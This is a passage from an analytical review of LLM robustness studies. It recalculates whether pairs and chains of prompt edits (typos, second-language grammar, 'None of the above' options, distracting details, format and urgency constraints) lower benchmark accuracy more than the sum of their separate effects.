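Six of the eight models lose more accuracy than the sum of the single-edit losses, by 10 to 27 points. This excess is at least 23 questions per model, far more than in most of the pairs. The curve of the accuracy scale accounts for roughly two fifths of the excess. The same six models also lose more than the log-odds calculation predicts, though GPT-4 exceeds the prediction by only 3.5 points. Log-odds calculated from overall accuracy are a rough guide, so the exact share due to the curve is uncertain.

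We can't tell from Llama-3.1-8B's results how the edits interact, because the drops from the five single edits add up to twice the accuracy it had to lose. DeepSeek-R1 is a real exception, since the whole chain lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points, less than the 9.7 it lost from stray characters alone.

The six models may not be six independent cases. GLM-4, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have nearly identical results throughout AutoEvoEval, and on World History their drops differ by at most 6 points for any edit. By contrast, in Li and colleagues' tests, six kinds of edit lowered accuracy by an average of 10.3 points each for GPT-3.5-turbo but only 4.4 for GPT-4-turbo. Requests meant for different models in AutoEvoEval may have gone to the same one. All eight models also answered the same edited questions, so if the chain spoiled some questions, it spoiled them for all eight.

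Li and colleagues had already combined six edits in 2024. They reworded the question, reversed the order of the options, changed the labels and their punctuation, asked for a judgement on each option and put the options before the question. They report that ordinary tests overestimate GPT-4-turbo by 25.8 points, which is its accuracy on the unedited questions minus the share it answered correctly both before and after the edits. The combined drop in accuracy can't be larger than this, and the six single-edit drops add up to 26.2 points. So together these edits lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by no more than the sum of their separate effects, even though they included relabelling, reordering and moving the options, as Wu and Liu's chain did. Wu and Liu's later chain differed mainly in adding stray characters and "None of the above", so those two edits are the most likely sources of its extra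 drop in accuracy.

### The 52.9 percent headline

AutoEvoEval says in its summary that combining edits "amplifies adversarial effects by up to 52.932%". That number is the total accuracy drop from the rule-based chain, in points, averaged over the eight models, so it includes the damage that the five edits would have done separately. The introduction says instead that chains can degrade accuracy up to 50.036 percent more than single edits. That figure is exactly 52.932 minus 2.896, the drop from shuffling the order of the options, which is the mildest of the four single edits in the pair experiment. A five-edit chain that did no more damage than the sum of its edits would also look bad by this comparison. The interaction, which is the drop beyond that sum, is 7.4 points.

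### Chains written by a language model

In another chain, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all five edits, and accuracy fell by 28.8 points on average. Wu and Liu's text lists the edits as rewriting the options with retrieved background, adding plausible wrong options, rewording the question, shortening it, and translating it between English and Chinese. Their results table gives the third edit as reversing the question instead of rewording it.

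With rewording, the single drops add up to 31.1 points, so the interaction is −2.4 points, and only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B lose more than their sums. With reversal, the drops would add up to 79.3 points, more than the average clean accuracy, and all eight models would have scored better after five edits than after the reversal alone, which lowered accuracy by 49.9 points. Rewording, the version given in the text, is therefore far more believable. It makes this chain roughly additive, since the observed drop lies between the sum and the 26.8 points that the proportional baseline predicts.

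The remaining chain mixes both kinds of edit. It rewrites the options, adds irrelevant options and plausible wrong ones, and shuffles the order. Together these edits lowered accuracy by 23.0 points. AutoEvoEval describes the rewriting as applied twice in its text but lists it once in its table. The single-edit drops add up to 20.5 points if we count it twice and 17.4 if we count it once, so the interaction is positive either way, at +2.4 or +5.5. Even with the larger sum, every model except Llama-3.1-8B lost 3 to 10 points more than its single-edit drops predict. This is the most consistent evidence of superadditivity in AutoEvoEval, and it doesn't involve a "None of the above" option. It also fits the pair results, where adding irrelevant options and shuffling compounded most.

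Wu and Liu published accuracy only at the end of each chain, so we can't see where the losses occurred. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) includes the intermediate rounds of a similar experiment, which started with claims that every tested model had judged correctly. Reversing the meaning of those claims lowered average accuracy from 100 to 68 percent, and further rounds of editing lowered it more slowly. Starting with claims that every model got right exaggerates the first fall somewhat, because some of those answers must have been lucky.

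### Why do six models score below chance?

After the rule-based chain, six models scored between 4.2 and 14.8 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Mistral-small scored lowest, with ten right answers out of 237. Either something leads these models away from the right answer, or the grader marks some right answers wrong.

Attraction to a wrong option has the most evidence. When "None of the above" replaces the right answer, no remaining option matches what the model learned, and it has to reject three plausible alternatives. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made only this change to 13,346 MMLU questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 66 to 9 percent, and Mixtral-8x22B's from 73 to 16. The researchers attribute the drops to training on many exam questions in which such an option is present but wrong. Their wording, "None of the other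 answers", avoids a flaw in Wu and Liu's version, where "None of the above" can be the first option, with nothing above it.

*LANTERN* (2026) replaced a wrong option with "None of these", and on most benchmarks the accuracy of most models rose slightly. This also suggests that models avoid such options, because the edit would then leave fewer wrong answers that they are likely to pick. How often models pick such an option also depends on how plausible the other options are. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models picked a correct "none of the above" in at least 93 percent of lists when the other options were random, but in only 7 to 37 percent of lists from a legal dataset when the other options were the question's own wrong answers.

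On World History, however, every model except Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 47 percent with this edit alone, so it can't explain the collapse by itself. In other subjects, the edit was enough to cause a collapse, lowering GPT-4 from 78.6 to 23.2 percent in psychology and Gemini 1.5 from 66 to 12 percent in mathematics. A plausible explanation is that most models can reject the three wrong options on World History until stray characters and an unfamiliar layout make that harder, and they then choose a wrong option that looks right. This would produce a large positive interaction and would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 avoided the collapse. In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' experiment, the two most resistant models were DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, both of which reason at length before answering.

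Relabelling is a weaker explanation. A model might reply "C" out of habit when the options are V, E, M and U, but random labels alone lowered accuracy on World History by at most 5.9 points for the models other than Llama. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that changing the labels shifted accuracy on legal questions by at most 2.7 points for three newer models. Habit could still matter more when the options come first and the text is garbled, but nobody has tested that combination separately.

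Grading faults could also push scores below 25 percent. The answer key can't be generally wrong, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5 percent with it. But guessing yields 25 percent only if a model picks exactly one option. Li and colleagues let models select several. If Wu and Liu did the same, a question with four options has 15 possible selections, only one of which is right, and random selection would score under 7 percent. Choosing too many options was the main reason for GPT-4-turbo's losses in the 2024 experiment, where the share of answers with the right option plus a wrong one rose from 12 to 21.7 percent.

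The grading shows signs of trouble even on unedited questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 14 percent on the original mathematics questions and 18 percent on the original medical ones, both below chance, while the slightly older Llama-3-8B reached 64 percent on MMLU in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the unedited World History questions, 29.451 percent, corresponds to 69.8 right answers out of 237. A fractional count suggests that the grader gave partial credit, which should be impossible on questions with one right answer.

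Attraction to wrong options probably caused most of the collapse in accuracy, and the grading made it look somewhat worse. Counting which options each model chose would show which explanation is right. Attraction would produce many choices of the same plausible wrong answer, habit would produce letters that were not on the list, and overselection would produce several letters in one answer.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 points in its thinking mode, more than in its standard mode, on tests of 100 questions per task. The results for DeepSeek-R1 therefore don't show that long reasoning protects models from edits in general.

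The chain's most damaging edit, replacing the right answer with "None of the Above", may lower accuracy much less now than it did in 2025. Liu, Weng and colleagues made this edit to 6,235 exam questions and tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. No model lost more than 1.9 points, and two scored slightly higher. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. They used logic and aptitude questions instead of MMLU and applied the edits one at a time. In AutoEvoEval, DeepSeek-V3 lost a total of 24 points from five separate edits but 45 from the chain, so small drops from single edits don't guarantee that the newer models would withstand all five together.

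## Do pairs of edits to wording, spelling and context add up?

On questions with one right answer, two edits to wording, spelling or context usually lower accuracy by about the sum of their separate drops, or by less. Losses larger than the sum appear in some tests of free-form writing and in simulated medical consultations where the patient invents symptoms. They may also occur in an experiment with small text edits, but its researchers did not compare the loss from each pair with the sum of the losses from the single edits.

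Most edits in AutoEvoEval's chains changed a question's answer options or layout, which ordinary users have little reason to do. Misspelled words, unusual grammar, stray punctuation and needless details are closer to what people type.

### Second-language English with typos

Liu and colleagues ran the most complete test of a single pair of edits. They first rewrote benchmark questions to imitate beginners in English who speak Arabic, French, German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. The Arabic version, for instance, leaves out articles and mismatches subjects and verbs. They then inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters to imitate typing errors, at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7.

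Liu and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on six benchmarks, with each question in four versions: clean, rewritten, with typos, and rewritten with typos. Three of the benchmarks have fixed answers: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text). The other three ask for free-form writing.

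The table shows the MMLU results at the highest typo rate, averaged over the eight languages. A positive interaction again means that the combined edits lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate drops; Liu and colleagues use the opposite sign. The last column shows the drop that the proportional baseline predicts. Some figures differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop from rewriting | Drop from typos | Sum | Combined drop | Interaction | Proportional baseline |
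|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 20.2 | 19.7 | −0.5 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 21.0 | −1.7 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 18.3 | −1.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 20.6 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 26.9 | −12.8 | 34.1 |

The weakest of the three claims, that two edits together lower accuracy more than either one alone, held in 95 of the 96 combinations of model, language and typo rate. In the remaining combination, the difference was a tenth of a point.

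No model lost more than the sum of the two separate losses at this typo rate, and three of the four came within half a point of the proportional baseline. Typos seem to make a model miss about the same fraction of the questions it would otherwise get right, whether or not the grammar is unusual. Adding the effects in log-odds instead would predict drops of 20 to 26 points for these three models, which is more than they lost. So there is no sign that unusual grammar makes a model more sensitive to typos.

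In their text, Liu and colleagues report an interaction of 0.108 for ChatGPT-5.2, which would mean that the combined drop is 10.8 points smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. But the accuracies in their table, averaged over the three typo rates, give an interaction of almost exactly zero. If 0.108 were right, ChatGPT-5.2 would have scored about 79 percent with both edits, eight points higher than with the rewriting alone. Calculating the interaction from the table reproduces the published figures for the other three models, so the 0.108 is probably a mistake.

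Llama-3-8B's large overlap depends on a clean score that looks doubtful. The score is 69.2 percent, identical to Qwen2.5-7B's, and it falls to 58.7 with the lightest typos. The other three models lose at most 2 points from those typos, and Llama-3-8B loses only about 1 point from them when the question is in second-language English. Any error in the clean score would change the interaction by the same amount, because the clean score is used in both single-edit drops but only once in the combined drop. Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured 64 percent for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. Using that as the clean score would shrink the model's average interaction over the three typo rates from −11.2 points to −6.0.

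We can also leave out the clean score and compare light typos with heavy ones. Going from the lowest typo rate to the highest lowers Llama-3-8B's score by 8.6 points on standard English and 5.4 on second-language English. The effects of the two edits still overlap, but much less than the published interaction suggests. Liu and colleagues' explanation, that an already low score can't fall much further, may therefore account for a smaller effect than they thought.

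On GSM8K, the interaction averages −0.1 points but varies widely, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. At the highest typo rate, the sums of the single-edit drops range from 24 to 41 points across models, while the combined drops range only from 26 to 33. The models with the smallest sums therefore lost slightly more than predicted and those with the largest sums lost less, so the average looks additive. On HellaSwag, rewriting lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points and typos by about 3, and every model lost slightly less from the pair than the sum of its losses from each edit alone.

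Language background mattered more than any interaction with typos. On GSM8K with heavy typos, the combined drop was about 24 points for French-style English but 36 to 37 for Arabic- and Spanish-style English. The languages ranked in the same order without typos. On MMLU, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 4.9 points higher on French-style than on Arabic-style questions without typos and 4.2 points higher with heavy typos, so typos did not widen the gap between these groups of users.

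### Several grammar changes in one sentence

A dialect changes several features of a sentence at once. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She is always studying". One rule of African American English removes the verb, giving "She always studying", and adding a second rule gives "She always be studying". Pan, Choi and colleagues applied such rules to questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks and tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini.

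Pan and colleagues examined three harmful dialect rules more closely: dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase, using "it" where standard English has "there", and replacing "you" with "y'all". They looked only at questions that a rule could change and that the model had answered correctly in standard English. On these questions, each rule alone produced at least 45 percent of the accuracy loss from all of a dialect's rules combined. For Appalachian, African American and Southern English, the share was 64 to 85 percent.

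If one rule causes most of the loss, the others can't add much to it. That could be because their effects overlap with the first rule's, or because they do little harm. To find out which, we would need to measure the loss that the remaining rules cause on their own. The three rules were picked because they were especially harmful, so a typical rule would account for a smaller share of the loss.

Pan and colleagues expected typos to compound the damage from dialect. The nearest test of this is Liu and colleagues' MMLU results, which used second-language grammar instead of dialect. Adding typos lowered accuracy further, but by no more than typos alone would have.

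### When there is no single right answer

Liu and colleagues found much less regular results on the three benchmarks that ask for free-form writing. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o grades the model's replies in a conversation for helpfulness, correctness, depth and clarity. IFEval uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows the instructions. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4o compares each reply with a reference answer, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins.

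The interactions below are averages over languages and typo rates.

| Benchmark | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (grade) | +0.21 | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.03 |
| IFEval (points) | −8.4 | +6.3 | −9.8 | −0.4 |
| AlpacaFarm (points) | +5.1 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.1 |

On MT-Bench, ChatGPT-5.2's clean grade was 4.40. Rewriting alone lowered it by 0.47 and the heaviest typos alone by 0.22, for a sum of 0.69. Both edits together lowered it by 0.21 more than that sum, which makes the loss almost a third larger. But the same model lost less than the sum on IFEval, and Qwen2.5-7B also lost more than the sum on some benchmarks and less on others. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than the sum on all three benchmarks.

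DeepSeek-V3.2's result on IFEval shows that a single-edit test can miss a weakness. Rewriting the clean instructions in second-language English lowered its score by only 0.6 points. When the instructions also had typos, the same rewriting lowered the score by about 7 points on average (the 0.6 points plus the interaction of 6.3).

On AlpacaFarm, all four interactions are positive. ChatGPT-5.2 won 92.2 percent of comparisons on clean prompts, but a ceiling effect would explain little of its 5.1-point interaction, because adding the effects in log-odds raises the predicted loss by only about half a point. At the highest typo rate, Llama-3-8B lost 24.4 points against a sum of 21.1, and that loss is also about 3 points more than the log-odds calculation predicts. These results are the study's best evidence that two edits together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

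They are still weak evidence about accuracy. A win or a grade from GPT-4o reflects its preferences as well as whether the reply was correct. Liu and colleagues also ran the tested models at a temperature of 1.0, so the same prompt can produce different replies. All the interactions for one model on one benchmark share a single clean score, so if that score came out too low by chance, every language and typo rate would appear to show a superadditive loss.

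The averages also contain mistakes. Liu and colleagues give an overall interaction of +0.03 for MT-Bench, but their four models average +0.07. For IFEval, they give −1.0 points, but the models average −3.1. Another check supports the direction of the MT-Bench result. Averaged over models, rewriting and heavy typos lowered the grade by a total of 0.68 when tested separately, while applying both lowered the four grading categories by an average of 0.76.

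Liu and colleagues suggest that unusual grammar and typos may disrupt different parts of writing a reply, which would make their combined effect less predictable than it is on multiple-choice questions. They did not test this idea, and it wouldn't explain why the combined effect on the same model can be superadditive on one benchmark and subadditive on another.

The effects of two changes can also overlap on measures other than accuracy. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far cues in a prompt shift a model's answers when the model adapts to the user. Two cues together produced only about two-thirds of the shift expected from adding their separate effects. This shift isn't a loss of accuracy, but it shows that effects can overlap without accuracy reaching a floor.

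### Many pairs of small edits on one model

Liu and colleagues studied one pair of edits in depth, while Romanou and colleagues, in Brittlebench, tested many pairs on a single model and benchmark, Qwen3-8B on MMLU. Their edits include typos, missing function words such as "of" and "the", split and merged words, extra spaces, emotional phrases, and quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. They applied one edit, then a second to the result, and checked that the second did not overwrite the first.

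Most pairs lowered accuracy more than a single edit did, and the worst lowered it by about 45 percent. Romanou and colleagues write that combining edits rarely offsets a loss, although their heatmap's caption mentions "counteracting effects" between some pairs. They never compare a pair's drop with the sum of its two single-edit drops, so neither statement shows whether the combined loss exceeds that sum.

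The 45 percent could be the total loss from both edits or only the further loss from the second. The caption describes the heatmap as showing drops from the clean score, but it also describes each row as showing the additional effect of the second edit.

A rough comparison suggests that the worst pair was probably superadditive. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the two most harmful single edits for Qwen3-8B were five quotation marks at each end of the prompt (16.5 points) and typos (8.5 points). These drops sum to 25 points, and even doubling the larger drop gives only 33, well short of the pair's 45. But the single edits may do more harm on MMLU than on average, so settling the question would require their drops on MMLU alone.

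The order of the edits made a large difference for some pairs. For example, if the first edit merges "of France" into "ofFrance", a program that then deletes function words no longer finds the "of".

Large differences between orders are unlikely to be due to chance. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, so luck in the choice of questions moves accuracy by well under a point. But the edits themselves are random, and Romanou and colleagues ran the model once per prompt. Repeating a pair of edits with new random typos would show how much of a given difference comes from the order.

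Qwen3-8B may also be unrepresentative of other models, because the edit that lowers its accuracy most hardly affects the stronger ones. The table shows the accuracy drop from each single edit, again averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Quotation marks around the prompt | Typos | Random extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
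| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 4.5 |

Combining typos with extra spaces would be a more demanding test for Claude Opus 4.5 than any pair that includes quotation marks. Nobody has published that test, but Tran's software library has made it easier to run. The library includes ten of Brittlebench's edits and can reproduce the rule-based ones exactly, so another team could apply the same pairs in both orders to a newer model.

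### A distracting instruction and extra details

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, added text to GSM8K problems without changing the arithmetic. In one problem, Claire eats a three-egg omelette every morning, and the model has to work out how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks. The answer is seven. They made two kinds of addition:

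- a distracting instruction at the end, such as a request to put the name of a colour before every adjective
- related but unnecessary details, such as Claire's interest in fitness and her belief in a breakfast rich in protein

The study tested thirteen models with a distracting instruction, with extra details, and with both. The instruction alone lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and the details alone by 7.0, for a sum of 15.5. Together they lowered it by 12.9 points, so the interaction is −2.6 points. The 66 percent increase in loss reported in the study's summary is relative to the average of the two separate drops, about 7.8 points. If the effects simply added, that increase would be 100 percent.

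Each test used 56 questions, so the results are easier to follow as numbers of right answers lost.

| Model | Distracting instruction | Extra details | Sum | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Command R+ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 23 | +11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
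| Gemma 2 27B | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| o1-preview | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 11 | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 6 | 14 | 7 | −7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 3 | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12 | 10 | 22 | 12 | −10 |
| All models | 62 | 51 | 113 | 94 | −19 |

Four models lost more right answers from the combined edits than from the single edits added together, one lost the same number, and eight lost fewer. GPT-4o, one of the four, exceeded the sum by one question. The twelve models other than Command R+ lost 71 right answers from the combined edits, while their losses from the single edits add up to 101.

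On average, the two additions together lowered accuracy more than either did alone, but even this weakest form of compounding appeared in only five of the thirteen models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, lost three right answers with the extra details alone but only one when a distracting instruction followed them.

Many of these differences could be due to chance, because Chatziveroglou and colleagues drew new questions for each condition instead of reusing the same 56. If a model's true accuracy is about 80 percent and each of the four accuracies comes from different questions, the interaction has a standard error of about six questions. None of the thirteen interactions reaches twice that, not even Command R+'s. The experiment gives no good evidence that the two additions amplify each other, but it is too small to rule that out for particular models.

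Each model also wrote its own extra details, under instructions not to alter the problem, so the details differed between models. A model that wrote clumsy or confusing details would have made its own test harder.

Some additions may have offset part of the damage by prompting a model to work through a problem step by step, which Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed sometimes happened. That might explain why many models lost less accuracy from combined edits than the sum of their losses from single edits. But Command R+ was one of the models that most noticeably worked step by step, and it had the largest combined loss, so the explanation doesn't fit every case.

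### Newer models and invented symptoms

ChatGPT-5.2 is the newest model in these tests of paired edits, and several stronger models have come out since. The closest paired test on newer models comes from medicine. In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each play a doctor who questions a patient and then gives a diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient from a script in each of 85 cases. The patient could be cooperative, difficult in one way, or difficult in two ways at once.

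These are changes to a patient's behaviour over a whole conversation, not edits to a fixed question. But the design has the same four conditions, so we can calculate interactions from the published accuracies. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Pair of behaviours | Sum of drops | Combined drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms, speaks incoherently | 20.0 | 37.9 | +17.9 |
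| Invents symptoms, denies findings | 32.7 | 41.4 | +8.7 |
| Invents symptoms, withholds information | 32.2 | 38.6 | +6.4 |
| Withholds information, speaks incoherently | 7.5 | 9.6 | +2.1 |
| Withholds information, denies findings | 20.2 | 18.8 | −1.4 |
| Withholds information, dominates the conversation | 18.1 | 11.5 | −6.6 |

All three pairs with invented symptoms lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, and by more than the proportional baseline that Luo and colleagues used. Of the fifteen combinations of pair and model, thirteen exceeded the sum. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro when the patient also withheld information and DeepSeek V3.2 when the patient also denied findings.

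Luo and colleagues describe the effects as somewhat more consistent than they were. They report that every model fell below the proportional baseline on every pair with invented symptoms, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was about 4 percent above it when the patient also withheld information. All five models lost less accuracy than the sum of the two separate losses when the patient withheld information and dominated the conversation, which is one of the three pairs the paper calls purely additive. Those two behaviours overlap because both keep facts from the doctor, and a fact already lost to one can't be lost again to the other.

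The largest interaction involves a behaviour that did not lower average accuracy by itself. When the patient spoke incoherently but otherwise cooperated, average accuracy rose by 2.4 points, perhaps because the rambling answers revealed slightly more information. When the patient was also inventing symptoms, incoherent speech lowered average accuracy by 15.5 points. If the small gain is real, the effect changes direction, and no rescaling of accuracy can make the two behaviours' effects additive. The gain could easily be chance, since Luo and colleagues ran each case once per model. The fall is less likely to be chance, because accuracy dropped in all five models.

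In one case, a pair of patient behaviours caused errors that neither caused alone. The patient had a harmless inner-ear disorder that brings on short spells of dizziness when the head moves. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only invented symptoms or only withheld information. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The invented details suggested this more serious condition, and the patient withheld the facts that would have ruled it out, such as how short the episode had been. The fifth model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got it right by asking whether the dizziness began after a change of head position.

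Luo and colleagues looked at cases that a model diagnosed correctly with a cooperative patient and with each difficult behaviour alone. When the patient combined invented symptoms with another difficult behaviour, models failed 35 to 44 percent of these cases. For the other three pairs of behaviours, models failed 11 to 16 percent. Some of the failures in those three pairs are probably due to ordinary variation between conversations.

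However, invented symptoms are false evidence that might also mislead a careful human doctor. A typo or an awkward sentence usually leaves the facts in place, so we can't assume the result holds for edits that preserve the correct answer. It does suggest testing pairs of edits on benchmark questions, where one edit makes a wrong answer more attractive and the other hides the clue a model would need to reject it.

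## Do several prompt constraints or code changes together hurt programming accuracy more?

When a model had to read a program with three changes, its accuracy fell on average by slightly more than the sum of the drops from each change alone. Combining extra demands in a prompt produced results further from the sum, but mostly because demands that helped separately stopped helping together. Programming suits this kind of test because a computer can check an answer by running it.

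### Output format, persona and urgency

Jadhav and colleagues used HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and the model's code has to pass hundreds of tests. They varied three parts of the prompt:

- format: no requirement, JSON or XML (two standard ways of labelling data so that other software can read it)
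- persona: none, a generic developer, or a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience
- urgency: none, a request for thorough and accurate work, or an emergency in which someone could lose their job

This factorial design covers every combination, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts. Five OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 answered all the problems under each prompt, giving 22,140 answers.

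The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores with no constraint and with one. Jadhav and colleagues report some of these, and the rest can be calculated from their predictions for the combinations.

| Prompt | Problems solved | Accuracy | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare problem | 121 | 73.8 | |
| JSON | 130 | 79.3 | +9 |
| XML | 133 | 81.1 | +12 |
| Generic persona | 115 | 70.1 | −6 |
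| Expert persona | 117 | 71.3 | −4 |
| Moderate urgency | 135 | 82.3 | +14 |
| Extreme urgency | 136 | 82.9 | +15 |

Jadhav and colleagues predict the score for a combination by adding the change from each single edit to the bare score. For JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency, the prediction is 121 + 9 − 4 + 14 = 140 problems solved, or 85.4 percent. GPT-4o-mini solved 120, or 73.2 percent. The interaction (predicted minus actual) is therefore +12.2 points, which they print as −12.2.

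The next table covers all eight combinations of three constraints for both GPT-4o models. GPT-4o's bare score was 79.3 percent.

| Combination | GPT-4o-mini: predicted | Observed | Interaction | GPT-4o: predicted | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, expert, moderate | 85.4 | 73.2 | +12.2 | 85.4 | 84.8 | +0.6 |
| JSON, generic, moderate | 84.1 | 73.2 | +11.0 | 85.4 | 84.8 | +0.6 |
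| JSON, expert, extreme | 86.0 | 75.6 | +10.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | −0.6 |
| JSON, generic, extreme | 84.8 | 75.6 | +9.1 | 82.9 | 79.3 | +3.7 |
| XML, expert, moderate | 87.2 | 79.3 | +7.9 | 94.5 | 87.8 | +6.7 |
| XML, generic, moderate | 86.0 | 81.7 | +4.3 | 94.5 | 86.0 | +8.5 |
| XML, generic, extreme | 86.6 | 83.5 | +3.0 | 92.1 | 84.8 | +7.3 |
| XML, expert, extreme | 87.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 | 92.1 | 85.4 | +6.7 |

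On average, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points below the prediction and GPT-4o 4.2 points below, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 1.7 and 1.3 points above it. Jadhav and colleagues left the fifth model, o3-mini, out of this analysis because it solved only 59.8 percent of the problems when nothing was added to the prompt, far fewer than with almost any addition.

### Format and urgency cause the shortfall

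Jadhav and colleagues call this quantity a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the effects of single constraints. The result therefore combines interactions between two constraints, such as format and urgency, with any effect that occurs only when all three are present. To isolate that three-way effect, they would also have to subtract the interactions of the three pairs.

Their published averages are enough to do this for GPT-4o-mini. For example, its scores on the nine prompts without a persona average 79.5 percent. The first table gives five of these scores (the bare problem, two formats and two kinds of urgency), so the other four, which combine a format with urgency, must average 79.0 percent. The same method works for the other pairs.

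| Pair of constraints | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and urgency | 89.0 | 79.0 | +10.0 |
| Format and persona | 77.1 | 78.4 | −1.3 |
| Persona and urgency | 79.6 | 80.6 | −1.1 |

These three interactions add up to +7.6, the same as the average for all three constraints together, so the pure three-way interaction is about zero. The whole shortfall comes from combining a format with urgency, and the personas slightly reduced it.

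### Gains that fail to add

Jadhav and colleagues call their result "super-additive degradation". It is superadditive by the definition used here, but the model lost little accuracy. Both formats and both kinds of urgency raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when used alone, so the sums of their separate effects were large gains. The combination that fell furthest below its sum, by 12.2 points, scored only 0.6 points below the bare prompt, a difference of one problem out of 164.

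Of the 16 results in the second table, only two are below the model's bare score, both by one problem. Across the 27 prompts, GPT-4o-mini scored highest (84.8 percent) with a combination of three constraints and lowest (70.1 percent) with the generic persona alone. Combining constraints mainly produced gains smaller than the sum of the separate gains, rather than compounding harm.

The ceiling on accuracy explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's largest shortfall, since adding the effects in log-odds still predicts 84.8 percent. The ceiling may matter more for GPT-4o, because the summed effects of XML and moderate urgency predict 94.5 percent, higher than any of the five models scored under any prompt.

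The bare prompt may be part of the problem. Apart from the system message that sets the persona, it contains only the unfinished function, with no request to complete it. If a model sometimes responds badly to this prompt, almost any added instruction could help, and a second one would add little further benefit. The scoring software could have a similar effect if it sometimes fails to find the code in a free-form answer.

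The results for o3-mini fit this explanation. Its accuracy rose from 59.8 percent to between 77 and 92 percent with any constraint, even a persona. The personas went into the user's message for o3-mini but stayed in the system message for GPT-4o-mini, where they did not help. Jadhav and colleagues instead attribute the gain to o3-mini's hidden reasoning, which they think benefits from a clear output template.

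An unusually low bare score would also inflate every interaction, and with three constraints the inflation would be twice the error in the score. If GPT-4o-mini's bare score were 3.8 points too low (about six problems), correcting it would remove the whole average shortfall.

The significance tests only compare one prompt with another, so they don't show whether the constraints interact. One test compares the single constraint with which GPT-4o-mini scored highest to the combination of three with which it scored lowest. The reported odds ratio and scores imply that the model solved 22 problems only with the single constraint and 6 only with the combination (p = 0.004). But picking the best of six scores and the worst of eight makes a large difference likely even by chance.

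### Why gains can overlap

Two additions to a prompt may supply the same missing information. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, tested all 32 combinations of five additions meant to help a model write a function:

- the function's first line, or signature, which names its inputs
- two examples of inputs and the right outputs
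- a list of available software packages
- a developer persona
- a request to think step by step

On 221 tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 47.1 percent, with the step-by-step request alone, to 57.5 percent, with the signature and the examples. Accuracy was lower with all five additions than with just those two. The signature and the examples both show what kind of input the function takes, so adding one makes the other less useful.

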